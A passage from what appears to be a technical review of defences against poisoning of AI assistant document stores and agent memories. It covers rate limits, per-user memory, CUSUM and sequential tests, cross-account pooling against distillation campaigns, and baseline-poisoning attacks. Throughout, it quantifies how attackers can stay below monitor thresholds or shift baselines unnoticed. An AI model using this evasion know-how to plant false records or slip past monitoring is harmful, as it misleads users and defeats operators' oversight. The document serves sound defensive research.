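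They recommend capping the number of accounts per phone number. A low enough cap keeps an attacker from spreading the price of one number over many accounts, without raising the price for someone with a single account, though a family that shares a phone may run into it. If a service requires a more expensive resource instead, honest users can bear more of the cost than attackers, because an honest user buys it for one account and an attacker uses it for many. Any phone requirement also excludes customers who have no number or do not want to give it.

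These measures raise the cost of an attack that uses many accounts. The attacker who wrote the false refund ticket needed one account and, at the prices above, would have paid $2.10.

### Separate memory for each user

If an agent keeps a separate memory for each user, records that an attacker writes from their own account never reach anyone else's session. This separation works even against an attack that takes a single message, which quotas and more expensive accounts fail to stop.

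Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker can get around this separation with a disguised identity, such as a hijacked account. This takes considerably more effort, because the attacker has to take over an account for each victim, whereas one poisoned record in a shared memory can affect every user who asks about the target. Poisoning through outside content, as in *Hidden in Memory*, is probably easier because the attacker needs no account.

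Separate memories also lose much of the benefit of a shared one. Sunil and colleagues explain that the medical-records agent in their study shares its memory among doctors, nurses and other staff because one person's queries help the others. With separate memories, a nurse's agent could not draw on a query that a doctor's agent had already answered. Each memory would also hold fewer genuine records. Since a few relevant records can crowd out a small attack, a sparse memory may be easier to poison once an attacker gains access.

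The retailer cannot separate its help articles by customer, since they exist to answer everyone's questions. It could keep each customer's tickets in a store that only that customer's sessions can search. The false refund rule would then have misled nobody else, but the assistant would have lost access to every solution staff worked out for other customers.

### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have tested a rate limiter against the poisoning of a document store or an agent's memory. Dong and colleagues argue in part of one sentence that several cooperating attackers could defeat a rate limit, but they tested neither this claim nor the accompanying one about disguised identities. The bound on attack time supports their claim about rate limits if the attackers can divide the work. They should be able to do this in a shared memory, where one attacker's records are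 available when the next sends a query.

Sunil and colleagues assume an attacker whose queries are limited only by rate limits, but in their attack experiments they chose the number of attack prompts themselves and did not use a rate limiter. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das tested a detector that uses bursts of writes as one of its signals. It flags suspicious groups of records but does not cap requests. OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard*, a tool that checks what an agent reads from and writes to memory, includes a detector for unusually rapid changes, but its documentation gives no threshold or test results for this detector.

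The closest measurements come from web caches, which store copies of pages so that servers do not have to regenerate them. *Web Cache Overflow* (2026) tests an attack that fills a cache with the attacker's entries to lower the hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer. The simulated normal traffic came from ten addresses, each sending ten requests a second. The researchers tried limits from one to 50 requests a second and slowed the attacker to match each one.

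The limits reduced the damage, but an attacker who stayed under them could still fill the cache gradually. Limits below ten requests a second also lowered the hit rate for ordinary visitors, even without an attack. The researchers add that an attacker could deliberately trigger a limiter to get legitimate users blocked. Filling a cache takes many requests, which a limiter can slow down. A limit that ordinary users can tolerate is likely to have much less effect on an attacker who needs 15 writes, and especially on one who needs a single write.

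## Why timing statistics need more events than a short attack supplies

A timing monitor could in principle catch an attacker who stays under every rate limit, but it needs enough events to distinguish the attacker's requests from ordinary variation.

In a hypothetical example, an account sends an average of 20 requests a day at random times. Its daily total follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. An attacker who controls the account adds about one request a day for ten days and then stops.

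### Counting requests in a window

The simplest monitor counts the requests in each window of time and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the account's daily total has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. With one-day windows and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the monitor raises an alarm on any day with 34 or more requests, which happens by chance about once a year without an attack. The attack raises the daily average from 20 to 21, which increases the probability of at least one alarm during the ten days from about 3% to about 5%.

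In a longer window the extra requests add up, but so does the random variation. Over ten days the account sends 210 requests on average instead of 200, and the standard deviation of a ten-day total is √200, or about 14. The excess is

10/√200 ≈ 0.7

standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about one time in four.

Even knowing which ten days to examine would help an operator little. For a given false-alarm rate, the best test that uses only this account's request counts compares the ten-day total with a threshold (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). If the operator accepts one false alarm per account per year, the threshold is 228 requests and the test catches about 11% of attacks. If attackers controlled ten of 100,000 accounts, the test would catch about one of them in ten days and raise about 2,700 false alarms.

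An exponentially weighted moving average avoids fixed windows by giving recent days more weight. If x_t is the count on day t, the monitor updates its average z by

z_t = λ·x_t + (1 − λ)·z_{t−1},

where λ sets how fast old days fade. With λ = 0.2, chance variation gives the average a standard deviation of 1.5, while ten days of attack raise it by 0.9. The excess is 0.6 standard deviations, slightly less than for the ten-day total, and it starts to fade as soon as the attacker stops.

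A monitor can also measure the gaps between requests. In the illustration, the average gap falls from 72 minutes to 69. If requests arrive at random moments, the average gap gives no information beyond the count, because it is roughly the length of the period divided by the number of requests.

### Adding up evidence

Sequential tests have no fixed window. They score each observation by how much more likely it would be during an attack than in ordinary use, and add up the scores until the total is decisive. For a day with x requests, the score is the log-likelihood ratio

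ℓ(x) = ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = x·ln(21/20) − 1,

where p₁(x) is the probability of x requests on a day of the attack and p₀(x) the probability on an ordinary day. A day with 30 requests adds 0.46, and a day with 15 subtracts 0.27. The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by e, or about 2.7.

The average score on a day of the attack is the relative entropy D, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how different the two patterns of behaviour are by the evidence that one observation supplies on average, and it is zero if they are identical. Here

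D = 21·ln(21/20) − 1 ≈ 0.025 nats a day.

The whole ten-day attack therefore supplies about 0.25 nats, which multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1.3.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, explain how to set these limits. To detect a fraction β of attackers and wrongly flag a fraction α of everyone else, an operator can set the upper limit to ln(β/α) and the lower one to ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)). For β = 99% and α = 1%, the limits are about 4.6 and −4.6 nats. At 0.025 nats a day, the test would take about 183 days on average to identify an attacker who kept going.

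Wald's test decides whether an account is behaving normally or not, on the assumption that its behaviour stays the same. If an attacker takes over an account after a year of normal use, the test will have cleared it long before. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ(x_t)).

The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. S_t is still near zero after a year of normal use, so evidence of an attack does not first have to offset a year of evidence against one.

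### How long CUSUM takes

Let γ be the mean time between false alarms. To a first approximation, the average delay between the start of an attack and the alarm is

ln(γ)/D.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, says he proved in 1971 that CUSUM achieves the best possible worst-case delay, to this approximation, as false alarms become rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model starts to make things up, gives the intuition that the detector must collect ln(γ) nats to keep false alarms that rare, and each observation supplies D nats on average. In that study each token supplied about 3.5 nats, so the shortest possible average delay was about 1.3 tokens.

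The request counts supply far less information, about 0.025 nats a day. Limiting false alarms to one per account per year requires ln(365), or about 5.9 nats, which takes about 240 days to accumulate at that rate. Across 100,000 accounts, the same setting still produces about 274 false alarms a day.

For a change this weak, however, the formula overstates the delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the bound behind it: with a threshold of h nats, the mean time between false alarms is at least e^h. A threshold of 5.9 is therefore safe, but it can be much too cautious. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove more accurate formulas for changes that are small in each observation:

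γ ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/D₀ and delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1)/D,

where D₀ is the average evidence against an attack from one ordinary day, here about 0.024 nats. By these formulas, a threshold of 5.9 would produce one false alarm per account in about 40 years. A threshold of 2.5 is enough for one a year, and it shortens the average delay to 65 days.

| False alarms per account | False alarms a day across 100,000 accounts | Average delay by ln(γ)/D | Average delay by the formulas for weak changes |
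|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3,333 | 138 days | 15 days |
| One a year | 274 | 240 days | 65 days |
| One in 274 years | 1 | 468 days | 276 days |

Even an operator who tolerated 3,333 false alarms a day would wait 15 days on average for an alarm on the attack, which lasts 10 days. If the threshold is set to allow one false alarm per account per year, the attack supplies about a tenth of the evidence needed to reach it.

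### An attack that ends before the alarm

All these delays assume that the attacker keeps going. CUSUM is mainly designed for persistent changes (*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, 2018). Even a small change eventually becomes visible if it persists. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies the same reasoning to attackers who copy a model by querying it through many accounts. If they imitate ordinary users more closely, the defender has to watch for longer, but some difference remains unless the imitation is perfect. These attackers have to keep querying the model to make progress.

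A poisoning attacker can stop once the false record is in place. In the illustration, each ordinary day after the attack lowers the CUSUM total by 0.024 nats on average while the total is above zero. About ten ordinary days cancel what the ten days of attack added, but the poisoned record can stay in the store for months. In the refund case, six weeks passed between the ticket and the assistant's bad answer, so any trace in the customer's request counts would probably have disappeared by then.

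Average detection delay is a poor measure for attacks that end this soon. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues that for changes of limited duration, researchers should instead measure the probability of detection within a fixed period. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) derives the best detectors on this measure. If the detector has to react to the first observation after the change, the best rule is a threshold on that observation. Adding up evidence helps only when the detector has time to collect more observations. For the ten-day attack, a detector using request counts can reach at most the 11% detection probability calculated earlier, at one false alarm per account per year.

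An attacker who knows how the operator has set the monitor can hide even longer. Ramtin and colleagues show that if the change is small enough for the chosen false-alarm rate, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. If the attacker adds one request every ten days, their formulas give an average of about 280 days before an alarm, compared with 365 days for an account with no attacker. Fifteen additions at that pace would take 150 days, and such a slow start could also shift the baseline.

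### What a more informative signal changes

Request counts do badly here because each request carries so little information. Suppose the operator also has a content check that fires on 50% of attack requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones. A single firing supplies

ln(0.50/0.005) = ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats,

as much as the request counts would supply in about 187 days of uninterrupted attack.

On average, the account's 200 ordinary requests in ten days set off the check once, and the ten attack requests set it off five more times. If the operator raises an alarm at four or more firings in ten days, an innocent account triggers it about 1.9% of the time. The monitor now catches about 91% of attacks, compared with 11% for counts alone, and has a slightly lower false-alarm rate.

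The same check is much less useful against an attack that takes one request. It would fire on half of such attacks, but an operator who responded every time it fired would face 10,000 false alarms a day across the 100,000 accounts.

### How network defenders caught slow attackers

Network security has dealt for longer with attackers who slow down to avoid detection. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) reports an attack on a server that used SSH, a standard method of logging in to remote machines. Over 32 hours the server received 216 login attempts, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 an hour. The attacker was evidently trying to stay below the thresholds at which common tools ban an address. *SSHafe* (2026), which describes a new detector for password guessing, reports that rule-based tools such as Fail2Ban still miss slow or distributed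 attackers.

Sequential tests worked much better on failed attempts than on request counts. Jung and colleagues studied port scans, in which an attacker tries many network addresses to find a vulnerable server. Earlier detectors counted the addresses a source contacted in a fixed period. Snort, for example, flagged a source that contacted five different addresses within 60 seconds, so a scanner could evade it by slowing down.

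The new test's only input was whether the source's first connection to each address succeeded. Jung and colleagues assumed that ordinary users succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%. Each failure then adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 nats, and each success subtracts the same amount. Four failures in a row total 5.5 nats, which exceeds the limit of 4.6, whether they take a second or several hours. Each connection attempt by a scanner adds 0.83 nats on average, about 34 times as much as a day of request counts in the illustration.

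In a day of traffic from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test identified 96% of the scanners after each had tried about four addresses. Snort found 13%, and a third detector, Bro, found 15%. The comparison favours the new test because Jung and colleagues had labelled most of the scanners by their high failure rates, which they acknowledge is nearly circular. The recordings covered only 24 hours, so they cannot show how the test handles a scan that lasts for weeks. Jung and colleagues add that a scanner could evade the test by mixing in connections to servers already known to be active. They did not try to detect scans divided among many machines.

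In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) used eight years of login records from the same laboratory to study both long-running and distributed attacks. They combined all password logins at the site, divided them into groups of 100, and counted the failures in each group. In ordinary use about seven logins in 100 failed, mostly because people mistyped or forgot their passwords.

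They ran CUSUM on these counts and tuned it to detect an increase of ten failures per group. Each group added its number of failures minus 12 (the usual seven plus a margin of five) to a running total. An attack that raised the failures to 17 per group would add five points each time and pass the threshold of 20 after about five groups, or one day's logins. By then the attacker would have made about 50 guesses.

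Their model predicted one false alarm per 3,720 groups. At five groups a day, that is one every two years, although the paper gives two a year. After they removed likely attackers from the data, the detector raised 12 false alarms in eight years.

On the full data, the detector flagged 99 periods as distributed attacks, and nine were false alarms. Javed and Paxson grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns. A detector that counted each attacking machine's failures on a single server would have missed all of them. One that added up each machine's attempts across the whole site could have caught many, but not those with the lowest rates. In one of these, 1,734 machines each made fewer than six attempts an hour on average. Attackers broke into an account in two of the campaigns, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of the break-ins.

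After login failures had revealed an attack, Javed and Paxson worked to identify the machines involved. They first excluded machines with a history of successful logins under the same username, then looked for machines that tried the same servers or usernames. They also used the timing of the attempts to link machines that had no clear targets in common.

The method still could not detect attacks below a certain size. At the chosen setting, an attacker could make about 45 guesses a day on average without being detected. A password guesser has to keep up that pace for a long time, but 45 requests in one day would be enough for most of the poisoning attacks described so far.

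Javed and Paxson also found that login failures varied more than a simple chance model predicts, partly because one failed login affects the next. Requests to an assistant probably vary more than a Poisson model predicts, since people ask several questions in a row and then none for days. If the standard deviation were twice the Poisson value, one extra request a day would supply about a quarter of the information calculated above.

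### Whether poisoning leaves failures to count

Scanners and password guessers fail often because they cannot know in advance which address or password will work, and the network or server reveals each failure immediately. Poisoning has no obvious equivalent. When a store accepts a false document, it logs a successful write, and if the document ranks too low to be retrieved, it looks like any other unretrieved document. Attackers can also make many of their mistakes in private, as with CorruptRAG.

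An operator could create a record of failures by reviewing documents before they enter the store. Suppose the retailer's staff reject 5% of ordinary tickets and 60% of poisoned ones. With these invented rates, each rejection would add ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5 nats, to a customer's score in the port-scan test, so two in a row would exceed the limit of 4.6. But an attacker whose first ticket gets through leaves no failure, and one who opens a new account for each ticket leaves at most one per account.

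An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 stored the *MemPoison* record in its memory in only a fifth of attempts, so an attacker might need about five tries. An operator could log the messages that an agent doesn't store. But the agent presumably leaves many ordinary messages unstored too, so one unstored message would be much weaker evidence of an attack than a wrong password.

### When timing does help

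Timing is more useful when an attack needs many requests, such as the 50 to 75 of a MINJA attack. If the attacker sent that many within ten days from the account in the illustration, the ten-day total would have a more than 90% chance of reaching the threshold of 228. If the attacker sent one a day, a 75-request attack would last longer than the average CUSUM delay of 65 days. In either case, the monitor has a reasonable chance of raising an alarm before the attack is complete.

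A burst of writes can stand out after only a few events if the operator counts writes separately from reads. Suppose a customer files a ticket once every 100 days on average, and the operator sets a CUSUM monitor to detect an increase of one ticket a day. A day with one ticket adds ln(1.01/0.01) − 1, or about 3.6 nats, to the monitor's score, and a day without a ticket subtracts 1 nat. At the cautious threshold of 5.9 nats, the monitor raises an alarm when two tickets arrive at most two days apart, but never for a single ticket.

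If customers filed tickets independently, such a pair would occur by chance about once in 11 years per customer, or 25 times a day across 100,000 customers. The real number would be higher because people often write again when the first reply does not solve their problem. The attacker behind the false refund rule filed only one ticket, so would not have set off this monitor.

Scripts may also act at regular intervals. To remove automated jobs from their data, Javed and Paxson tested whether logins were spread evenly across the seconds of the minute and the minutes of the hour, as logins by people should be. One job they removed had run every six minutes for a year. They applied the test only to machines with at least 50 logins in three days, far more events than most poisoning attacks produce.

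Ten requests can be enough to reveal a timing pattern if the pattern is exact. One request in the same minute of every day for ten days is very unlikely to be chance. But a scheduled report would produce the same pattern, and an attacker can avoid it by adding a random delay to each request.

A single write can be informative if the attacker has to time it to a known event. Suppose a search tool copies a public wiki every night at 2 a.m., and other editors usually remove false statements within the hour. An attacker would do best to edit the page just before the copy. If honest edits arrive evenly through the day, only one in 288 falls in the last five minutes before the copy. An edit in that period therefore gives up to ln(288), or about 5.7 nats, of evidence, which is more than the content check gives when it fires once.

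At about 3,300 edits a day, roughly 12 would fall in those five minutes, few enough for a person to read. The operator could also copy the wiki at an unpredictable time, or accept only text that has survived for a day. Either change would remove the advantage of a last-minute edit, but the operator could then no longer use edit timing to detect the attack.

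## Pooling evidence across accounts and weeks

Javed and Paxson added up failed logins across a whole site to catch attackers who used many machines. The operator of an AI service can also combine evidence from many accounts, but ordinary requests rarely fail, so it needs other signs that accounts are working together. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to imitate them.

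### Campaigns run through thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that sent over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. In one campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. In another case, one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies mainly through IP addresses and request metadata.

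Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how much request volume per account can vary. A campaign it attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly three million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the campaign quickly moved to a second pool. Moonshot AI, by contrast, relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account sent five or six a day, about as many as a typical customer of the retailer's assistant. A limit of 20 queries per account per day would have severely restricted the first campaign but barely affected the second.

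### How a monitor finds groups from their queries

Attackers can hide their IP addresses and payment details, so Khilar studied what a provider could still learn from the queries alone. The study used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each IP address as one account. Khilar developed the method on about a million user messages from 56 weeks, then froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks, because results on the data used to develop a method tend to be too optimistic.

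Each simulated campaign had 50 colluding accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. A typical ordinary account sent about as many, so no colluding account stood out by volume.

The monitor first converts every query into an embedding and summarises each account by the topics it returns to. For each of several hundred frequencies ω, it adds up a wave over the account's queries:

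ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x)),

where φ(x) is the embedding of query x. If the queries cluster on one topic, the terms line up and give a large total. If they are scattered, the terms largely cancel.

Next, the monitor subtracts what the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would have produced and rescales the difference, so that popular topics do not count as unusual. The result is a vector y for each account. Its direction shows which topics the account favours more than other users do, and its length shows how strongly it favours them.

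Colluding accounts should have arrows that point the same way. The best of the detectors removes the week's average arrow and then measures the similarity of accounts a and b by the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|), with R_aa = 0.

The main eigenvector of this table of similarities gives the most weight to accounts that share a direction. The monitor's suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that together carry half the weight. The monitor then scores how strongly the group concentrates on a broad topic and lowers the score for near-identical queries, which are common in harmless groups that use templates.

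The monitor raises an alarm only if a score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks without a campaign. It computes those past scores from whole weeks of real traffic because ordinary users also act together. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same homework the night before a deadline.

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, a 2026 study of social media, shuffles the links between accounts and the items they share to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance. It then combines evidence across several kinds of behaviour, which could help when the evidence from each is weak. However, shuffling also breaks up harmless groups, so those groups may look suspicious in the real data. In one of Khilar's simulations, a detector calibrated on individually resampled accounts raised false alarms 31% of the time, while calibration on whole past periods kept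 the rate for the full set of detectors at 0.6%.

### Which campaigns it caught

The table gives detection rates in the 17 later weeks for three versions of the monitor. One compares accounts by the length and direction of their arrows, and another by direction alone. The third also uses direction alone but allows up to 20 suspect groups instead of one.

| Traffic added to the week | Length and direction | Direction only | Direction, up to 20 groups |
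|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with half of them replaced by real users' prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random prompts from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless maths benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Pooling helped against the simplest campaigns. In the development weeks, monitors that scored accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

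Padding an account with ordinary prompts shortens its arrow but hardly changes its direction, so the direction-only detector could still find many padded campaigns. Its detection rate was 50% to 57% across three versions of the campaign, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% when it examined all of a week's reasonably active accounts together. It also worked when five accounts sent the most distinctive queries to draw attention away from the other 45, while the detector that used arrow length flagged only the five decoys.

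The harmless benchmark run triggered the alarms as often as the copying did. The monitor detects a group that has moved onto an unusual topic, whatever the reason. If the retailer recalled a kettle, the monitor could flag the customers who wrote in about it as a campaign.

These tests also made the colluders unrealistically easy to find. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, whereas 50 colluders on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms near 1% and still caught most campaigns. The main difficulty was selecting the right accounts. In one test, the detector that used arrow length caught every campaign when colluders made up 20% of accounts and none when they made up 0.5%, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. The colluders would still have scored above that threshold if the detector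 had selected them as a group.

A provider that already knows some of a campaign's accounts can do much better. In populations of up to 10,000, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and recovered 96% to 100% of them by adding the 50 accounts with the most similar arrows. This result also relied on thresholds chosen in hindsight and on knowing the campaign's size. Even so, it suggests that a provider could start from accounts linked by shared payment details or addresses.

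### The benign-coordination barrier

In any week, some group of ordinary users will have the highest coordination score, and the monitor raises a false alarm if its threshold is below that score. To be detected, a campaign therefore has to score higher than that group, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring ordinary group exceeds in only 1% of weeks.

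The barrier depends on the service's own customers, and a provider can measure it without having seen an attack. In a simulation with 100 accounts, about one close-knit group of ordinary users per window was enough to cut detection from 100% to zero. The barrier can also change over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared direction in real weeks with the strongest in shuffled weeks. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so harmless coordination had become much stronger.

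When a campaign behaves exactly like a group of ordinary users, a simple bound applies. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of other traffic, and the detector may raise a false alarm in at most a fraction α of weeks. A week with the campaign then looks the same as a week with the harmless group. If the detector catches the campaign with probability P, it also flags the harmless group with probability P, which produces false alarms in at least π·P of all weeks. Therefore

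P ≤ α/π.

If customers with a common complaint write in together one week in ten, a detector with a 1% weekly false-alarm rate can catch at most 10% of the poisoning campaigns that look like them. More data on the same features does not raise this limit, so the provider needs another feature that differs between these customers and attackers.

Relayed requests, like those in the Moonshot case, may come close to this limit because real customers wrote them. Khilar did not test relays, and relay accounts might still differ from ordinary ones, for example by switching abruptly between several people's conversations.

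### How much an attacker can hide in ordinary traffic

An attacker without a supply of customers can reuse prompts that real users have sent and slightly raise the share on the topic of interest. Suppose ordinary users send a fraction p of their queries on that topic, and the attacker sends n queries with m more on the topic than usual. For small m, the relative entropy over all n queries is about

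m² / (2p(1 − p)n) nats.

To stay hidden from a test with false-alarm rate α, the attacker has to keep this below about ln(1/α), which gives

m ≈ √(2p(1 − p)·n·ln(1/α)).

Under this square-root law, a campaign that sends four times as many queries can send only twice as many extra ones on its topic. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries fell in the maths region that Khilar studied. A campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680. At the ordinary rate, about 291 of them would concern maths, and with α = 1% the law allows about 51 more.

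The calculation assumes an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch, and real monitors perform far worse. In the least detectable campaign in the table, half the prompts, or about 820 a week, concerned maths. An ideal monitor would need only three or four queries to collect enough evidence against this campaign, but the actual detectors missed it at least 96% of the time.

Fifty-one useful queries in twelve weeks is very few for someone copying a model, but could be ample for a poisoning attacker. Suppose the retailer's monitor counts new documents about returns, which make up 1% of the 100,000 documents that arrive each month. By the same formula, an attacker could add about 95 documents in a month before triggering an alarm. Fifteen false tickets would supply only about 0.11 nats of evidence, far below the 4.6 needed at a 1% false-alarm rate.

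Several added documents are much easier to detect on a quiet topic. If one new document a month is normal, fifteen more provide about 29 nats of evidence by the exact formula (the approximation fails for such small counts). That would be enough even if the retailer monitored 10,000 topics, which raises the evidence required to about 14 nats. However, a single extra document provides only about 0.4 nats, and one may be all the attacker needs on a quiet topic.

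### When the attack becomes part of the baseline

A monitor has to update its baseline as customers' habits change. An attacker who starts gently can use these updates to make the attack look normal.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed how an attacker can poison a detector for unusual traffic on a network's main links. Each week the detector learned the main patterns of the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged, and it raised an alarm when new traffic did not fit them. The attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic along one route unnoticed, and prepared by adding small, irregular amounts of traffic to that route. The detector did not flag these additions, so it learned from them and treated large swings on that route as normal.

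*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that after an attacker spent one week preparing, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the share of floods that went undetected rose from 3.67% to 28%. A slower version of the attack, called Boiling Frog, spreads the preparation over several weeks. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

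Khilar found the same weakness in the query monitor. When a campaign grew steadily through the eight weeks before the test, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for the direction-only detector and from 89% to zero for the version with several groups. A long history did not dilute the effect, because the threshold depends only on the highest 1% of past scores. Once more than 1% of the past windows contain the campaign, its own scores set the threshold.

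One remedy is to make the baseline less sensitive to extreme values. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance in their detector with a measure based on the median, which greatly reduced the effect of the added traffic. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the baseline and past scores, and checking how far the current ones drift from them.

A frozen baseline helps only if it predates the attack, and it goes out of date. In the development weeks, a gradual start cut one detector's detection rate from 95% to 12%. A frozen baseline raised it to 44%, but false alarms occurred in 5.2% of cases instead of the intended 1%. Thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks and never updated did worse, with false alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign.

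An attacker who plants only a few documents has little need to increase volume gradually over several weeks. Suppose the retailer receives about 230 new documents on returns each week and raises an alarm if that number grows by more than 20% in a week. An attacker who increased the total by 15% a week could double it in five weeks without an alarm. But the first week's increase alone would allow about 35 false tickets, more than twice as many as a fifteen-document attack requires.

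### Testing a suspected group by slowing it down

A provider can also test for coordination by intervening. Khilar proposes that the provider decide at random each week whether to slow down a suspected group, and watch the 50 other accounts most similar to it. If the group and these accounts belong to the same campaign, its operator may move the delayed work to them, which would raise their traffic on the topic during or just after the weeks when the group is slowed.

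Twelve weeks allow 4,094 schedules with at least one slowed week and one normal week. The provider calculates how closely the other accounts' traffic follows the actual schedule, then repeats the calculation for the other schedules it could have drawn. If the actual schedule ranks in the top 1%, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison needs no baseline of past behaviour, so a gradual start cannot corrupt it.

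In simulations where the suspected group held about half the colluders, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. Campaigns that instead dropped the delayed work lost 40% of their output. The test raised one false alarm in 120 runs without any coordinated group.

However, the test did not distinguish attackers from legitimate teams. A team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of work and passed delayed jobs to colleagues set it off in 82% to 98% of runs. Khilar also estimated that for every real detection, 16 to 42 innocent accounts would be slowed down in populations of roughly 5,000 to 7,500. That is a considerable burden to impose for twelve weeks on suspicion alone. The slowdown would also come too late to stop the false refund ticket, whose author had no work left to move once the ticket was in the store.

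### What carries over to poisoning

Khilar's main tests included only accounts with at least ten queries in the week, and the tests on whole weekly populations required at least five. An account's choice of topics means little until it has made several queries. If fifteen accounts each file one false ticket, none of them reaches either minimum. A MINJA-sized attack of 75 requests, divided evenly among those accounts, would give each one five queries, enough for the lower minimum but not the main one. Khilar acknowledges that a patient attacker would hide among the excluded accounts.

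Including every account would not solve the problem, because the arrow for an account with one query points toward that query. Every customer who asked a single question about returns would then have an arrow pointing the same way as the attackers' arrows.

The attacker could instead use older accounts with a normal history. A customer who sends five requests a day sends 35 a week, so one false ticket would be under 3% of that week's activity, whereas even the padded campaigns devoted half their queries to the attack. Fifteen accounts would be only 0.015% of 100,000, less than a twenty-fifth of the smallest share Khilar tested.

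Hiding also hinders a poisoning attacker less than it does an attacker who collects answers to train a model. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign collected and found that campaigns which escaped every detector improved it at most 42% as much as an undisguised one did. Queries sent as cover taught the model nothing useful. But a false ticket is no less effective when its author also asks the assistant a hundred harmless questions.

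Links between accounts are more promising, because they can make a few events informative. Suppose the retailer knows that five customers verified their accounts with the same phone number, and each files a ticket in the same month. If 1% of tickets concern returns and the customers write independently, the chance that all five tickets concern returns is one in ten billion. For two customers, it is one in 10,000. But family members who share a phone number might all write about the same broken kettle, so an analyst would still need to read the tickets. This method also can't detect an attacker who uses only one account.

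Pooling could also help when many people unknowingly send the same poisoned request, as with the web-page summary buttons that Microsoft found. Each person who clicks sends the hidden instruction only once, so monitoring accounts separately would reveal little. An assistant's provider could instead look for identical text from many unconnected users. Khilar reads the Alibaba case this way and concludes that a fixed prompt let Anthropic link the accounts. A company could avoid an exact match by varying the wording behind each button, and the provider would then have to compare requests by meaning.

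## Detecting poisoned documents from when they arrive and who retrieves them

A defender can also monitor documents instead of the accounts that add them. Whoever filed the false refund ticket behaved like any other customer, but the store could still have recorded when the ticket arrived, which documents resembled it, and which questions later retrieved it. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) tested how well such evidence exposes a small group of poisoned documents. The evidence available when the documents arrived was almost useless against a careful attacker. Later retrievals exposed every attack tested, but the test left out the slow attacks that matter most here.

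### Filtering documents as they arrive

The study attacks a filter that Pathak and Sharma (2026) had themselves proposed two months earlier in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. The filter is meant to stop hubs, documents that appear in results for many unrelated queries. Hubs occur naturally in embedding spaces, but attackers can also make them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which one planted hub was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

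Their own scanner looks for hubs already in a store by running sample queries and counting how many retrieve each item. It found 90% of planted hubs when allowed to flag 0.2% of items, and all of them when allowed to flag 0.4%. A hub can do harm until the next scan, so Pathak and Sharma's filter applies the same kind of test before a document enters the store.

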